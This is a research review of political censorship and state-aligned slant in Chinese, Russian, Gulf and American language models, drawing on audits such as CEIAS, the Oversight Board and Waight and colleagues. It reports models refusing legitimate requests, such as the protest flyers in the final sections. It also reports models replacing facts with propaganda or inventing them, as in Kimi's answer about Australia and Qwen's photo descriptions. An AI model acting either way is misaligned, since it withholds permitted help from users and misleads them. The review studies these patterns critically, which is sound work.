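### Newer Chinese models

Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026), in *InfoOps Bench*, tested how readily models help to spread propaganda. A control experiment they ran in July 2026 is more useful here than their main result. They asked models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts, such as Finland's entry into NATO, and 50 well-supported claims critical of China, such as the army's violent suppression of the 1989 protests. They counted how often the models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

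DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote posts for 96 percent of the uncontroversial facts and 18 percent of the claims critical of China, a drop of 78 points. The drop was 64 points for Kimi K3 and 55 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but only 18 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote posts more often for the claims critical of China than for the uncontroversial facts.

GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, dropped only 7 points. Z.ai is subject to the same law as DeepSeek, so the mandate evidently doesn't determine how a model behaves when a foreigner uses it in English through an API. Z.ai may apply more of its restrictions through serving filters or when the model is used in Chinese, but Quelle and colleagues tested neither. They did observe a filter with Kimi, whose provider's own service blocked 55 of the 200 prompts about China before the model could respond.

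GLM 5.2 is also relevant to Pan and Xu's timing check. Its developer, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), built ChatGLM, the exception in their study because it refused less. Three years later, the company's model is again the exception. ChatGLM may have refused less because of who built it rather than because it came out before the rules.

Newer tests also give different results for accuracy. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven Chinese and two Western models that accept images as well as text, using photographs and questions on subjects such as Xinjiang and Hong Kong. To pass on accuracy, an answer had to include every expected fact and make no factual mistakes. In Chinese, the Chinese models failed 84 percent of the time and the Western models 92 percent. In English, the figures were 83 and 87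 percent.

This does not contradict Pan and Xu, because the two studies use very different standards. An answer that omits one of four expected facts fails the newer test but would almost certainly pass Pan and Xu's. All nine models were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and most of the prompts asked only for a description of a picture, so the high failure rates mostly reflect missing detail. But the study shows that Chinese models are no less accurate on political subjects by at least one measure, so a report that they are "less accurate" means little unless it specifies the test.

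Models in the same study refused about 4 percent of the time overall, but 25 percent of the time when the prompt named a subject and included no picture. Over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0 to 4.6 percent, while answers that favoured the official account rose from 4.8 to 33.0 percent. A falling refusal rate is therefore poor evidence that a model has become more open.

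### Political figures in six languages

Noels and colleagues cover more countries than any of these studies. They tested 14 models, mostly 2024 versions, including Chinese models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu and two Russian ones, Sber's GigaChat Max and YandexGPT 4 Lite. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" followed by the name of one of 2,371 political figures, in each of the six official UN languages that the model supported. Of 156,486 responses, 3.3 percent were refusals.

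Refusals often concerned the developer's own country. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, and the two Russian models most often refused questions about people born in Russia. The Russian models also refused many questions asked in Russian. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, YandexGPT replied that there were many websites on the subject and linked to Yandex's search page.

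Home bias in refusals also occurs in countries without mandates. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries. Google probably wanted to avoid controversies close to home, a commercial motive that Russian and Chinese companies may share.

Baidu's chatbot, Wenxiaoyan, seldom refused questions about Chinese figures but left out a lot, so measuring censorship by refusals alone can miss this behavior. Noels and colleagues counted an omission when a model did not mention a crime, human rights abuse or achievement that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. This measure is reasonable but has two serious weaknesses. Most of the models are Western, so the consensus is largely Western, and models that write short answers leave out more of everything. Claude, which wrote short answers, also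 had a high omission rate. For crimes, the English-language responses reached a consensus on only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, so the results on omissions about Chinese politicians are based on very few people.

### Russian models

Russia's values check has not started, so no audit can yet show the mandate's effects. Existing tests show how Russian models behaved before the check and will be useful later as a baseline.

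The most detailed test, by Policy Genome founder Ihor Samokhodskyi, covered six chatbots: Yandex's Alice, DeepSeek, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. In *The AI lens of cognitive warfare*, Samokhodskyi describes seven questions about the war in Ukraine, including who provoked it and whether Ukraine staged the Bucha massacre. According to Res Publica, two independent evaluators scored 126 answers, which works out at one answer per question from each chatbot in each of English, Ukrainian and Russian.

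*Russia's war in Ukraine* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports that Alice endorsed the Kremlin's account in six of its seven answers in Russian. In Ukrainian it mostly refused or gave pro-Kremlin answers, and in English it refused. The Western chatbots answered 86 to 95 percent of the questions correctly. The evaluators saw Alice begin to answer the English question about Bucha correctly, then replace its answer with a statement that it could not respond. The most likely explanation is a filter on the output, since the model had already produced the correct answer.

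With only seven questions, DeepSeek's reported rate of 29 percent for Kremlin propaganda in Russian amounts to two answers. Each chatbot answered each question only once per language, so another attempt could easily have given one or three. Alice's six out of seven is too high to be that kind of fluke, but it is evidence only about the war. Samokhodskyi's *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, the project's method page, also disclaims any attempt to "prove intent or infer causality".

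A much more casual test gave a different impression of Russian models. In *iva's shortform*, a user of the forum LessWrong had Claude write 21 questions that are sensitive in Russia and put them to the open-weight GigaChat 3. In Russian, the model refused three and gave a pro-Russian answer to three more. In English, it refused two. The same procedure with Chinese subjects and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B found a bias towards the Chinese Communist Party in 19 of 21 answers, in both languages. Claude also graded the answers, with no systematic check, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

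Russian companies may keep most of their restrictions in software around the model, which would explain the contrast between Alice and GigaChat. The GigaChat test ran the weights without Sber's own service, while Alice is a finished product. Noels and colleagues also found that GigaChat and YandexGPT often repeated the same denial word for word, which suggests a filter. Russian evaluators seem used to such replies. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), a benchmark for models that speak Russian, has a separate grading category for answers that a "censor" has replaced with a standard line such as "generative models cannot discuss such topics". But Alice and GigaChat come from different companies, and nobody has published a comparison of one Russian model with and without its filters.

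### Gulf models

The Gulf states have several national models, including Jais in the United Arab Emirates, ALLaM in Saudi Arabia and Fanar in Qatar. No well-known independent audit has tested whether any of them refuses questions about its country's government. The available results come mostly from developers and concern safety, though readers could easily mistake them for evidence about censorship.

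*Jais 3* (2026), published in November by the model's developers, reports that most of the new models score above 98 percent on "Arabic Regional Safety", a test of how they handle topics sensitive in the region. *Jais 2* (2026) compares several Arabic models on similar tests. Neither paper's scores measure how much a user can learn, because a model could score well either by answering a question about political prisoners fully and fairly or by politely giving no information.

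*Arabic Dataset for LLM Safeguard Evaluation* (2024) already includes suitable questions, such as whether Algeria's intelligence service tortures detainees and whether Egypt's former president Gamal Abdel Nasser was a dictator. But it was designed to test safeguards, so it does not measure whether answers contain the known facts. *FanarGuard* (2025), which describes a moderation filter for Arabic models, covers subjects such as blasphemy laws, secularism and homosexuality. A model could discuss all of these openly and still give no information about the ruling family. *UI-Level Evaluation of ALLaM 34B* tested the Saudi model through its public chat service, mainly on dialects, language skills and safety.

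Liu and colleagues' method would suit the region well. An auditor could ask the Emirati, Saudi and Qatari models the same question about a jailed critic in each of the three countries, in Arabic and English. If each model gave evasive answers only about its own country, neither general caution nor a shortage of Arabic text would explain the pattern well.

### How much of the gap comes from the mandate?

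Whether Chinese censorship in general affects what Chinese models say is a separate question from whether the rules for chatbots do. If China repealed the chatbot rules, a model trained on the Chinese internet would still know little about many protests, and its developer would still have to obey older laws on online content. Most of the evidence from audits is about the effect of censorship in general.

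China's rules very probably affect how often models refuse, and the best evidence comes from the regulator. In a report on a 2025 enforcement campaign, quoted by Pan and Xu, the Cyberspace Administration of China describes companies such as 360 improving their models' accuracy at "blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content". BaiChuan, which had refused more than any other model in Pan and Xu's study, stopped using questionable data sources. China's safety standard also sets a minimum refusal rate for forbidden questions.

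The size of the effect is unknown. BaiChuan's 60 percent and the 62 points reported by Liu and colleagues measure the combined result of law, data, commercial caution and engineering. Some of the behaviour appears where no mandate applies. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, tested ten commercial models. They refused 34 percent of requests for material critical of restrictive governments and 14 percent of requests for material critical of permissive ones. The Russian models avoided domestic politics at least a year and a half before Russia had an AI law, presumably because speech laws and dependence on the state already gave their developers enough reason to do so.

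Differences between Chinese companies suggest that developers have considerable freedom in how they comply. DeepSeek V4 Flash and GLM 5.2 came out under the same rules, but in English DeepSeek rarely repeats well-supported criticism of China, while GLM nearly always does. A comparison that included only one of these models would overstate the mandate's effect if it were DeepSeek and understate it if it were GLM.

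## What do these models say instead, and does the effect spread to other subjects?

When a Chinese model answers a sensitive question instead of refusing, it often gives the Chinese government's position or leaves out the facts that contradict it. Some models do this even when the question is about another country. The evidence is strong for Chinese subjects, but for other countries it comes mainly from one experiment, in which two of four models often did this in English and three often did in Mandarin.

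### What a refusal count misses

Refusals are easier to count than substitutions or omissions because models refuse in a few stock phrases. Yang and colleagues ran a keyword search for refusals on their own collection of answers. It caught 73 percent of the refusals but only 4.6 percent of the answers that favoured the official account. The problem is worse in Chinese, where models also deflect more.

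A refusal count can even rank models in the wrong order. Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, had people review 128 Chinese-language answers to provocative questions on subjects such as Tiananmen and Tibet. The reviewers judged 88 percent of GLM-4-9B's answers accurate and none of them propaganda. They judged 3 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's answers accurate and 94 percent propaganda, and for a small DeepSeek-R1 model the figures were 0 and 78 percent. Yet GLM refused 12 percent of the time and the other two never refused, so a refusal count would make GLM look like the most restricted of the three.

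Omission is harder still to detect. *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report by Colville, Yang and colleagues, distinguishes "hard propaganda", which uses slogans and blunt official claims, from "soft propaganda", which plays down criticism and selects what the user sees. The researchers asked the online version of Kimi-K2-Thinking to recommend exchange programmes that preserve Uyghur culture. In six separate attempts, its first choice was a study tour of southern Xinjiang run by two universities, one of which has worked with Xinjiang government bodies on publicity abroad. For Tibetan or Taiwanese culture, the same model suggested several international sources. The tour exists, and a user who has never heard of the alternatives cannot tell that they are missing.

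### Forty questions about 37 places

In 2026 Estonia's foreign intelligence service warned that DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda" when it discusses Estonia's security, according to the policy institute CEPA. The warning prompted CEIAS, a think tank in Bratislava, to run a much broader test, described in *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026). CEIAS asked four Chinese models (DeepSeek V3.2, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5) the same 40 questions about each of 36 countries and Taiwan. It asked them in English on April 2 and 3, 2026, and in Mandarin on April 28 and 29.

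The countries cover every continent and include both partners and rivals of China. The questions start with subjects like cuisine and geography, then move through the economy, elections and corruption to human rights, protest and surveillance. The last questions ask for each country's position on international issues such as the war in Ukraine and the South China Sea. There were 5,920 answers in each language, and CEIAS analysed the 160 about Taiwan separately.

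Anthropic's Claude then scored how far each answer had drifted towards China:

- 0: the answer is about the country in the question, and mentions China only where it is directly relevant
- 1: the answer contains mild, unnecessary references to China
- 2: material about China displaces much of the material about the country
- 3: the answer barely addresses the country and resembles official Chinese rhetoric

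The scale does not measure accuracy. An answer that invented a Kenyan election result would score 0 if it left China out.

In English, 551 of the 5,760 answers about countries other than Taiwan scored 2 or 3, just under 10 percent. In about 68 percent of those, the model abandoned the question completely. Questions about food, geography, history and education almost never produced these scores. On political opposition, 69 percent of Kimi's answers and 19 percent of DeepSeek's scored 2 or 3. Both models also received these scores, though less often, on the international order, United Nations reform and the coup in Myanmar. CEIAS found that the scores depended on the topic and not the country, even when comparing China's friends with its rivals.

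The table shows the share of answers that scored 2 or 3.

| Model | Ten most affected topics, English | Same topics, Mandarin | "What is [country]'s policy regarding Taiwan?", English | All 40 questions about Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 41% | 83% | 75% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 35% | 75% | 81% | 90% |
| Qwen 3.5 | about 14% | about 14% | 86% | 97.5% |
| GLM-5 | 8% | 62% | 42% | 50% |
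| All four | 24% | 59% | 71% | 81% |

The overall rise from 24 to 59 percent combines very different results from the models. The ten topics evidently include the question on Taiwan policy, which raises every model's average. On the other nine, the English rates are about 37 percent for Kimi, 30 for DeepSeek, 6 for Qwen and 4 for GLM. Qwen's rate stays below about 7 percent in Mandarin too. Qwen therefore adheres very closely to the Chinese position on Taiwan but hardly ever brings Chinese positions into its answers about other countries' politics. GLM does so often in Mandarin but rarely in English.

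The Taiwan policy question is also the hardest to score. Many governments, including Russia's, officially regard Taiwan as part of China, so an accurate answer about Russia will closely resemble Beijing's own position. The grader had to decide in each case whether the model was reporting the country's position or replacing it with Beijing's.

All four models were stricter on the 40 questions about Taiwan itself, resisting treating it as a country even on harmless subjects. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first stated that Taiwan is an inalienable part of China, then described Taiwanese food as part of Chinese cuisine. The word "national" may have prompted some of this, because it implies that Taiwan is a country. Asking about "food in Taiwan" would be a fairer test of whether the subject alone triggers this response.

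### How an answer about Australia becomes an answer about China

CEIAS asked Kimi K2.5, "How does Australia view the current international order?" China does not appear in the question. The answer had four sentences:

| Sentence, in summary | Subject | What the user learns about Australia's view |
|---|---|---|
| Australia takes part in the international order and is dedicated to peace and stability | Australia | Almost nothing, since nearly every government would claim this |
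| Under the Communist Party's leadership, China upholds peaceful development and promotes a "community with a shared future for mankind" | China | Nothing |
| China and Australia have extensive common interests and have maintained friendly cooperation | Both | Nothing, and it leaves out their disputes |
| China is willing to work with Australia to protect the international order and build an open world economy | China | Nothing |

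Kimi's answer starts to drift off topic in the second sentence, which would suit a question about China's view of the international order. The phrase about a shared future is Xi Jinping's, and the Communist Party added it to its constitution in 2017. The last sentence is a diplomatic offer on China's behalf.

A useful answer would mention Australia's alliance with the United States, its governments' support for a "rules-based order", and their worries about China's conduct in the South China Sea. It might add that China put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine in 2020, which makes "friendly cooperation" too favourable a description of the period. In the terms used for the Tellmar example, the model's answer combines omission with substitution. It looks like a 3 on CEIAS's scale, but a refusal count would record it as answered.

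Other answers in the experiment used the same few phrases. "Non-interference in internal affairs" comes from a 1954 Chinese foreign policy doctrine, and "suits its national conditions" is a standard reply to criticism of China's human rights record. When a model uses these phrases about Estonia or Mongolia, its answer is not based on either country's own views.

### How far to trust the experiment

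CEIAS used Claude to score the answers, without a panel of human raters who did not know which model had written each one. On this kind of task, AI graders sometimes flag too many answers and sometimes too few. In Frank's study, Google's Gemini labelled 43 of 96 answers as political evasion, and a human reviewer agreed on only 14. In Yang and colleagues' study, which used a different rubric, Claude caught only 44 percent of the answers that most of the human experts had marked as favouring the official account, though it wrongly flagged few others. CEIAS's rates could therefore be too high or too low.

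CEIAS also ran each question only once per model and language. It used the setting that makes a model's answers most repeatable, so a second run would probably have changed little. A bigger concern is that it worded each topic in only one way. Frank compared how models handled Chinese subjects and matching Western ones, first with 8 prompts and then with 32. With the larger set, the apparent gap for an earlier Kimi model shrank from 88 points to 9, and for one version of DeepSeek it disappeared.

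The third limit is that CEIAS reached the models through OpenRouter, an intermediary that passes requests to various companies hosting them. Those companies may add their own system prompts or run altered versions. Colville and colleagues found that Kimi-K2-Thinking, without internet access, gave official Chinese positions on religious freedom and Taiwan's democracy. On Kimi's own international website, where the model could search the web, it gave balanced answers that drew on sources such as Human Rights Watch. CEIAS warns that the Australian question may also get a different answer if the model is accessed another way.

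CEIAS did not test any models from outside China either. Any model might mention China when asked for the Philippines' position on the South China Sea, so without a comparison we can't tell how much of this is specific to Chinese models.

A stronger replication would run the published weights on the researchers' own machines and compare the results with those from each developer's service and from OpenRouter. It would add several American or European models, use at least five wordings per topic, and repeat each question at the settings that ordinary chatbots use. Professional translators would prepare the Mandarin version, which CEIAS translated automatically. Human raters who did not know which model wrote each answer would score a large sample in both languages and check the facts.

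Other tests have found less spread. Frank paired questions on Chinese subjects with questions on Western ones, such as Tiananmen with the 1970 Kent State shootings. All nine models answered the Western questions neutrally. This result conflicts with CEIAS less than it appears to, because Frank asked the Western questions in English and tested no Kimi models but several Qwen and GLM models, which also did well in CEIAS's English test. Results from Liu and colleagues, who changed the country in their requests, also suggest limited spread. The Chinese models refused far fewer requests set outside China, though still more than the American models did.

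### Photographs: from refusal to reframing

The best evidence of how models substitute other content instead of refusing comes from Yang and colleagues' study of models that interpret images. In August 2026 they reported 21,708 answers from their nine models, only two of them Western. They showed each model 200 photographs of political subjects and asked only for a description. They also presented 52 subjects twice, once in a photograph and once by name alone, and reduced 14 images in stages to silhouettes. They gave every model each prompt three times in Chinese and three times in English.

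Claude Opus 4.7 graded all the answers and GPT-5.5 graded them again. The graders recorded refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", meaning an answer that advances the government's account. Three human experts checked a sample of 200.

By Claude's grades, 16.0 percent of answers in Chinese favoured the official account, compared with 5.9 percent in English. All nine models favoured it more often when prompted in Chinese. Chinese models favoured it in 12.9 percent of answers and Western models in 4.0 percent. The gap was smaller by GPT-5.5's grades, at 14.4 and 8.9 percent, and nine models are too few to establish a difference between the groups statistically. Chinese models favoured the official account in 18.4 percent of answers about sensitive photographs, but in only 3.5 percent of answers about milder political pictures, such as the standard portrait of Mao.

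The figures for each Qwen generation show when the change came:

| Model | Refused | Favoured the official account | Median length of answer, in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Length alone does not seem to explain the official phrasing, although a longer answer has more room for it. When Yang and colleagues asked "What is happening in this image?" instead of asking for a description, the answers got shorter and favoured the official account more often.

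The oldest of these models described tanks in central Beijing in June 1989 as a "military parade" with an atmosphere of "celebration and unity". The newest described a memorial march for Tibetans who had set themselves on fire, accurately and at length, but then blamed the deaths on incitement by the Dalai Lama's "clique". The second answer is probably more persuasive, because a reader who checks its description of the placards and flags will find it correct. Refusal and propaganda can also occur together. Qwen3-VL declined to describe a photograph of a protest banner in Beijing, called the banner illegal, and urged people to report such material to the authorities.

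Of the answers that favoured the official account and failed the accuracy test, 57 percent invented or relabelled facts. The figure was 13 percent for the other failed answers, most of which only left things out.

Four generations are too few to prove a trend, and the last one has a new architecture and a slightly higher refusal rate than the one before it. The human experts agreed on official framing only 65 percent of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain. However, Frank found a similar change in Qwen's text answers. On 16 questions in Chinese, refusals went from 6 percent in Qwen2.5 to 25 percent in Qwen3 and then to zero in Qwen3.5. Gemini rated the remaining answers for propaganda, and its average score rose from 4.3 to 4.8 and then to the maximum of 5. It is unclear whether other companies have moved in the same direction. The photographs concern Chinese politics, so they offer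 no direct evidence about answers on other countries.

### Why would it spread?

CEIAS suspects that sensitive keywords are the cause, like those in the libraries that Chinese developers keep. A phrase such as "human rights" can apply to any country, which would explain why the topic affected the answers and the country did not. Small changes in wording can have large effects. Colville and colleagues asked NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot built on DeepSeek, about Taiwan's history "as its own country" and got a balanced answer. When they misspelled "its" as "it's", NurAI called Taiwan an inalienable part of China. Political terms in a request may also make the code that DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure.

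An ordinary keyword filter only blocks text, so it would not write a paragraph about Australia. Models can also give the official account when the prompt contains no sensitive word. Yang and colleagues showed their models the silhouette of a photograph from the 1989 hunger strike, and 9 of 54 answers favoured the official account. Silhouettes of a cat and a child produced no such answers. An auditor could test whether particular words trigger these answers by asking whether people in Estonia can criticise their government without getting into trouble. If Kimi answered that well but strayed from the subject when asked about "human rights in Estonia", the wording would be the cause.

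**Broad post-training** explains more. A developer preparing for the Chinese safety test has to train its model to answer many political questions acceptably, and most of them concern China. The model may learn a way of answering questions about human rights without learning to limit it to China. When Colville and colleagues asked Kimi-K2-Thinking in English about organising protests across borders, without naming a country, it began with what the law requires "in China". Developers also have little reason to correct this. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies unsure of what the regulator will punish may restrict more than they need to.

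*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a "Chinese government alignment" feature, a pattern of internal activity, in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. It describes a test that strengthens or weakens the feature while the model answers 30 questions about China. Researchers could check whether the feature is also active when a model answers a question about Australia. If it were, that would be good evidence that something the model learned about China is affecting its answers on other subjects.

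**Hidden instructions** are a third possibility. China Media Project's *Tokens of AI Bias* (2026) describes an attempt to expose them in Qwen3, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers asked about China's international reputation and wrote the start of Qwen3's reasoning themselves, with a sentence about needing to remember what it had been fine-tuned to say about China. Qwen3 continued with a list of rules, which included staying positive and avoiding criticism. For the United States, Kenya and Belgium, it listed rules to use neutral and objective language.

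The opening sentence told Qwen3 that such rules existed, so the model may have made up a plausible list. The contrast between countries is more informative, but it suggests that the effect does not spread to other subjects, at least in Qwen, which is consistent with Qwen's low rates in the CEIAS experiment. For Kimi and DeepSeek, the more serious possibility is that a host on OpenRouter added a system prompt containing a literal instruction. Running the weights locally would rule that out.

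The last possible explanation is **official text in the training data**. Much of what Chinese sources publish about other countries' politics comes from state media and the foreign ministry, so a model trained on it could repeat their phrases without being instructed to. This would help explain why GLM went from 8 percent in English to 62 percent in Mandarin. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment)* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on eleven subject areas and, according to CEIAS, found party slogans even in answers about culture and tourism.

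Training data cannot be the whole explanation, though. Alibaba presumably trains on much the same Chinese internet as its rivals, yet Qwen's rate did not rise in Mandarin. Lingua Sinica's *Alibaba's AI Bias Problem* describes an earlier test in which Qwen was more guarded in English. Asked whether negative opinion abroad threatened China's national security, Qwen openly discussed in Chinese and Danish how China manages public opinion, but its English answers resembled foreign ministry statements. A developer that wants to influence foreign readers, or fears embarrassment in front of them, could have trained a model to do this. The most direct check would be to put CEIAS's questions to versions of Kimi and DeepSeek that have had only pre-training. If those versions already turned questions about Australia into statements about China, the training text would be the main cause; otherwise, the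 developers must have added this behavior later.

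## Do models built without a mandate repeat state-favoured answers?

Some models built without a mandate do repeat state-favoured answers. American models describe the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese than in English, and several often refuse to write criticism of governments that punish their critics. No known law requires them to do either, and the US purchase conditions do not protect foreign governments' reputations.

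Models built without a mandate are the closest thing researchers have to a control group. If they give the Chinese government's view of a subject, as models built under its mandate do, the mandate can't be the only source of that view.

Suppose that Tellmar's newspapers reprinted the government's account of the dock "riot" thousands of times, while the court's judgment appeared on one website that has since closed. If a developer on another continent trains a model on a copy of the web, the model may describe the shooting as a riot even though the developer never thought about Tellmar.

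### State-written news in the training text

In *State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, Waight, Yang and colleagues looked for this effect in six linked studies. They began with two collections of what they call state-coordinated media, meaning news that the Chinese state wrote or selected. One contains 530,694 newspaper articles based on government scripts, and the other contains 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping Thought.

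The researchers compared these articles with the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open collection of web text for training models. Two documents matched if they shared enough five-word sequences that one had probably copied the other, or both had copied a third. About 3.1 million of the 189 million Chinese documents (1.64 percent) matched, which is 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia's own site. Among documents that mention particular leaders and political institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 percent.

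Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a developer that blocked state media sites would miss most of them.

Commercial developers rarely reveal their training data, so Waight and colleagues tested whether models had memorised phrases typical of state-coordinated media. In January 2025 they gave GPT-4o, Claude Opus and three other models the first ten words of each phrase. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. This is good evidence that the models were trained on such text, but it does not show that the training changed their answers.

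### Retraining Llama 2

The third study tested that directly. Waight and colleagues used Meta's Llama 2 13B, a fairly clean starting point because it had been trained on very little Chinese text. They trained each copy of it on up to 64,000 more documents of one kind: scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. They then used the same English examples to teach every copy to answer questions, and had GPT-4o compare the copies' answers about China with the original model's.

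After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The other two kinds of text also made answers more favourable, but by less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it is. The copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China "a democratic country", while the copy trained on ordinary web pages still called it autocratic.

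The effect was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. It also reached English.

The experiment is the paper's best evidence of cause and effect, because the copies differed only in the text they were trained on. It probably exaggerates the size of the effect in commercial models, though. The copies were trained on the Chinese documents last, and recent text tends to affect a model more than earlier text. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles are scattered among trillions of words.

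### The same question in two languages

If Chinese state text in training data affects commercial models, their answers should favour the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English. In November 2023, Waight and colleagues put political questions to GPT-3.5 in Chinese and English, then translated each pair of answers into one language. Nine research assistants, who did not know which language each answer came from, picked the more favourable one. They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3 percent of the time for questions about China. For other questions the figure was 52.8 percent, close to chance, so the answers to Chinese prompts were not more positive about everything.

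When AI models judged the answers, the same gap appeared in three other models from 2024. It also appeared with questions from real users. Several models also gave more favourable answers about Russia and North Korea in Chinese.

All of these models are now obsolete, so the researchers reran the test for the paper's publication. *Model Audit*, a page on the study's companion website, covers GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and several others. Every model's answers about Chinese leaders and institutions were more favourable in Chinese. The rerun leaves out questions that a model refused in either language, which removed nearly 24 percent of the questions for Gemini.

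Pan and Xu found that Chinese models refused only slightly less often in English than in Chinese. Censored text may therefore affect a model's tone more than its willingness to answer.

Comparing a model's Chinese and English answers can also miss the most slanted models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was the more favourable one only 59 percent of the time, because its English answers already praised China's "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the site, therefore compares different models in the same language. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages, at about 40 times the odds of the average model. The American models' slant is much smaller, so shared web text can't account for all of DeepSeek's.

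The last study extends beyond China to 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 percent of their national language's speakers, so that one government's control of the media could plausibly affect most of the text in that language. In January and February 2025, the researchers asked four American models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, there was little difference, or a slight tendency towards more favourable answers in English.

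This is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from the others in many ways. But the pattern survived some sensible checks. It persisted when Spanish or Chinese replaced English as the comparison language, and it did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China instead of the country itself. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports the same pattern for GPT-5.5. The researchers say they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models this way.

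The effect could be larger in small languages, where state media compete with fewer other sources. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes 118 million state media articles, found that state media make up as much as 17.8 percent of web data in Uyghur. A developer that wants a model to speak Uyghur well has little other text to choose from.

### Ten models and a protest flyer

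A model can favour a government through its tone or by refusing to help the government's critics. The Oversight Board tested for such refusals in March 2026 and published its report in July. It asked ten models to write a protest flyer and a satirical limerick about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five of them (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities. The other five (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States) either have no such laws or rarely enforce them.

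Refusal rates differed widely between models, averaging 34 percent for the restrictive countries and 14 percent for the freer places. These figures include some deflections, because a flyer or poem that contained no criticism counted as a refusal.

| Model | Refused, freer places | Refused, restrictive countries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
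| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| All ten, including Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 mini | 14% | 34% |

The gap remains without the two Chinese models, both from DeepSeek. The other eight, all American, still average about 34 and 16 percent. The Board used the models through cloud services with the optional safety filters turned off, so the refusals most likely come from the models themselves.

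The gap appeared only in requests for critical material. When the Board asked for a yes-or-no opinion, such as whether to support a government, models declined 41 percent of the time for both groups of countries.

### Deference, caution or error?

Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, concludes in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models are "somehow reflecting the speech restrictions" of repressive countries. The report itself is more careful and says it can't determine the cause.

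Some refusals look like deference to foreign law. When asked for a flyer about the King of Thailand, Gemini 3 Pro declined to write one that "violates lèse-majesté laws", which punish insults to a monarch. But local law predicts the overall pattern poorly. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote all five flyers about President Erdoğan. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, which protects political speech, compared with 7.5 percent for the other freer places.

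Caution on the user's behalf fits the evidence better. Most models refused requests for flyers more often than requests for limericks, and a flyer is more likely to get someone arrested. When models advised against protesting in a restrictive country, 57 percent of their explanations mentioned risk, compared with 12 percent for freer countries.

The Oversight Board stresses that it sent its requests from Australia, where the flyers would be legal. But each request began with a statement that there was a protest in the country concerned, and gave no sign that the user was in Australia. A model could reasonably interpret a request for a flyer against Xi Jinping as coming from someone about to carry it through a Chinese city. It could also have written the flyer and added a warning, which would respect the user's judgement more.

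The models' opinions are also evidence against loyalty to the governments they protected. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi, but only one of the 31 opinions it gave on China's leaders and institutions was favourable. DeepSeek V3.2 gave 60 such opinions, all favourable.

Plain error is also common. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explained one refusal by saying that it could not make flyers against world leaders "regardless of country", but it cannot have been following such a rule, because it wrote all five flyers that the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash come from the same company and generation, yet one refused 30 percent of requests about restrictive countries and the other refused none. Google is unlikely to have adopted a policy of deference and applied it to only one of them.

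Over-refusal that began as caution is therefore the most likely explanation for most of the gap, though deference could plausibly explain Gemini 3 Pro's answers about monarchs. An auditor could test this by specifying that the protest is in Brisbane, where neither the foreign law nor the risk of arrest applies. The auditor could also compare refusals for countries that enforce their insult laws with refusals for countries that have stopped. If refusals depend on the text of the law, they should be common in both groups.

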